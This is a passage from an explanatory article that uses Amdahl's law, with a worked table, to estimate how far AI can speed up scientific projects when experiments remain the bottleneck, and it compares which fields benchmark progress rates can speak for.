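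Robots can speed up some laboratory work. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automation mostly covers some kinds of chemistry experiment, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be extremely expensive. Simulations could replace some experiments, but the models behind them need data that often have to come from other experiments.

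You can calculate how much a slow stage holds back the whole project. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The parts of a project that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole project can go. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a project spends 40% of its time on reading, calculation and writing, and 60% on experiments. If AI makes the desk work ten times as fast, that 40% shrinks to 4%. The project then takes 64% of the original time, so it is about 1.6 times as fast.

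| Share of the work that speeds up | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 70% | 1.54 | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |

In the top row, AI that is 100 times as fast instead of ten times as fast makes the whole project only 6% faster, because experiments already take 94% of the time (60/64) when AI is ten times as fast. AI can therefore improve rapidly while the science it helps with hardly speeds up any further. This fits the scientists' reports that their bottleneck had moved.

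Checking the AI's work reduces the speedup. In the same example, AI saves 36% of the original time. If the scientist spends a quarter of the saved time on checking, the project takes 73% of the original time and is only 1.4 times as fast.

But the formula underestimates the speedup if AI also reduces the number of experiments needed. If better choices let the laboratory get the same result from half as many, experiments take 30% of the project's original time instead of 60%, and the whole project goes about 2.9 times as fast (1/0.34). In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 needed less than half of the experts' chip time to match their results, which suggests that savings of this size are possible in AI research. Nobody has shown the same in biology, where feedback from experiments is slower and often noisier. For an experimental science, it would be more useful to track how well AI chooses experiments than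 how quickly it solves problems on paper.

### Which sciences a rate measured in mathematics can speak for

The rate applies best to fields where a computer or a short calculation can check an answer. These include mathematics, much of theoretical computer science, and the parts of theoretical physics that consist of well-defined calculations, such as the problems in TheoPhysEval. The rate applies less well to whole physics projects, where the best agents passed only 27% of their runs on FrontierPhysics.

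AI research is an intermediate case. Agents can write code, run an experiment and read the result without a laboratory, but chips limit how many experiments they can run, and models still struggle with some of the judgment involved. Computational chemistry and biology are similar. Codreanu says such fields can "close the entire loop" on a computer, although they still depend on computing power, expensive simulations and good data.

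In experimental biology, medicine and most of materials science, the rate of progress on tests applies only to desk work. A chemist could reasonably use it to predict how soon AI will plan a synthesis or analyse a spectrum as well as a colleague. To predict how soon new materials or medicines will arrive, the chemist would also need to know how many experiments each one takes, how long those experiments last and how quickly laboratories are automating them.
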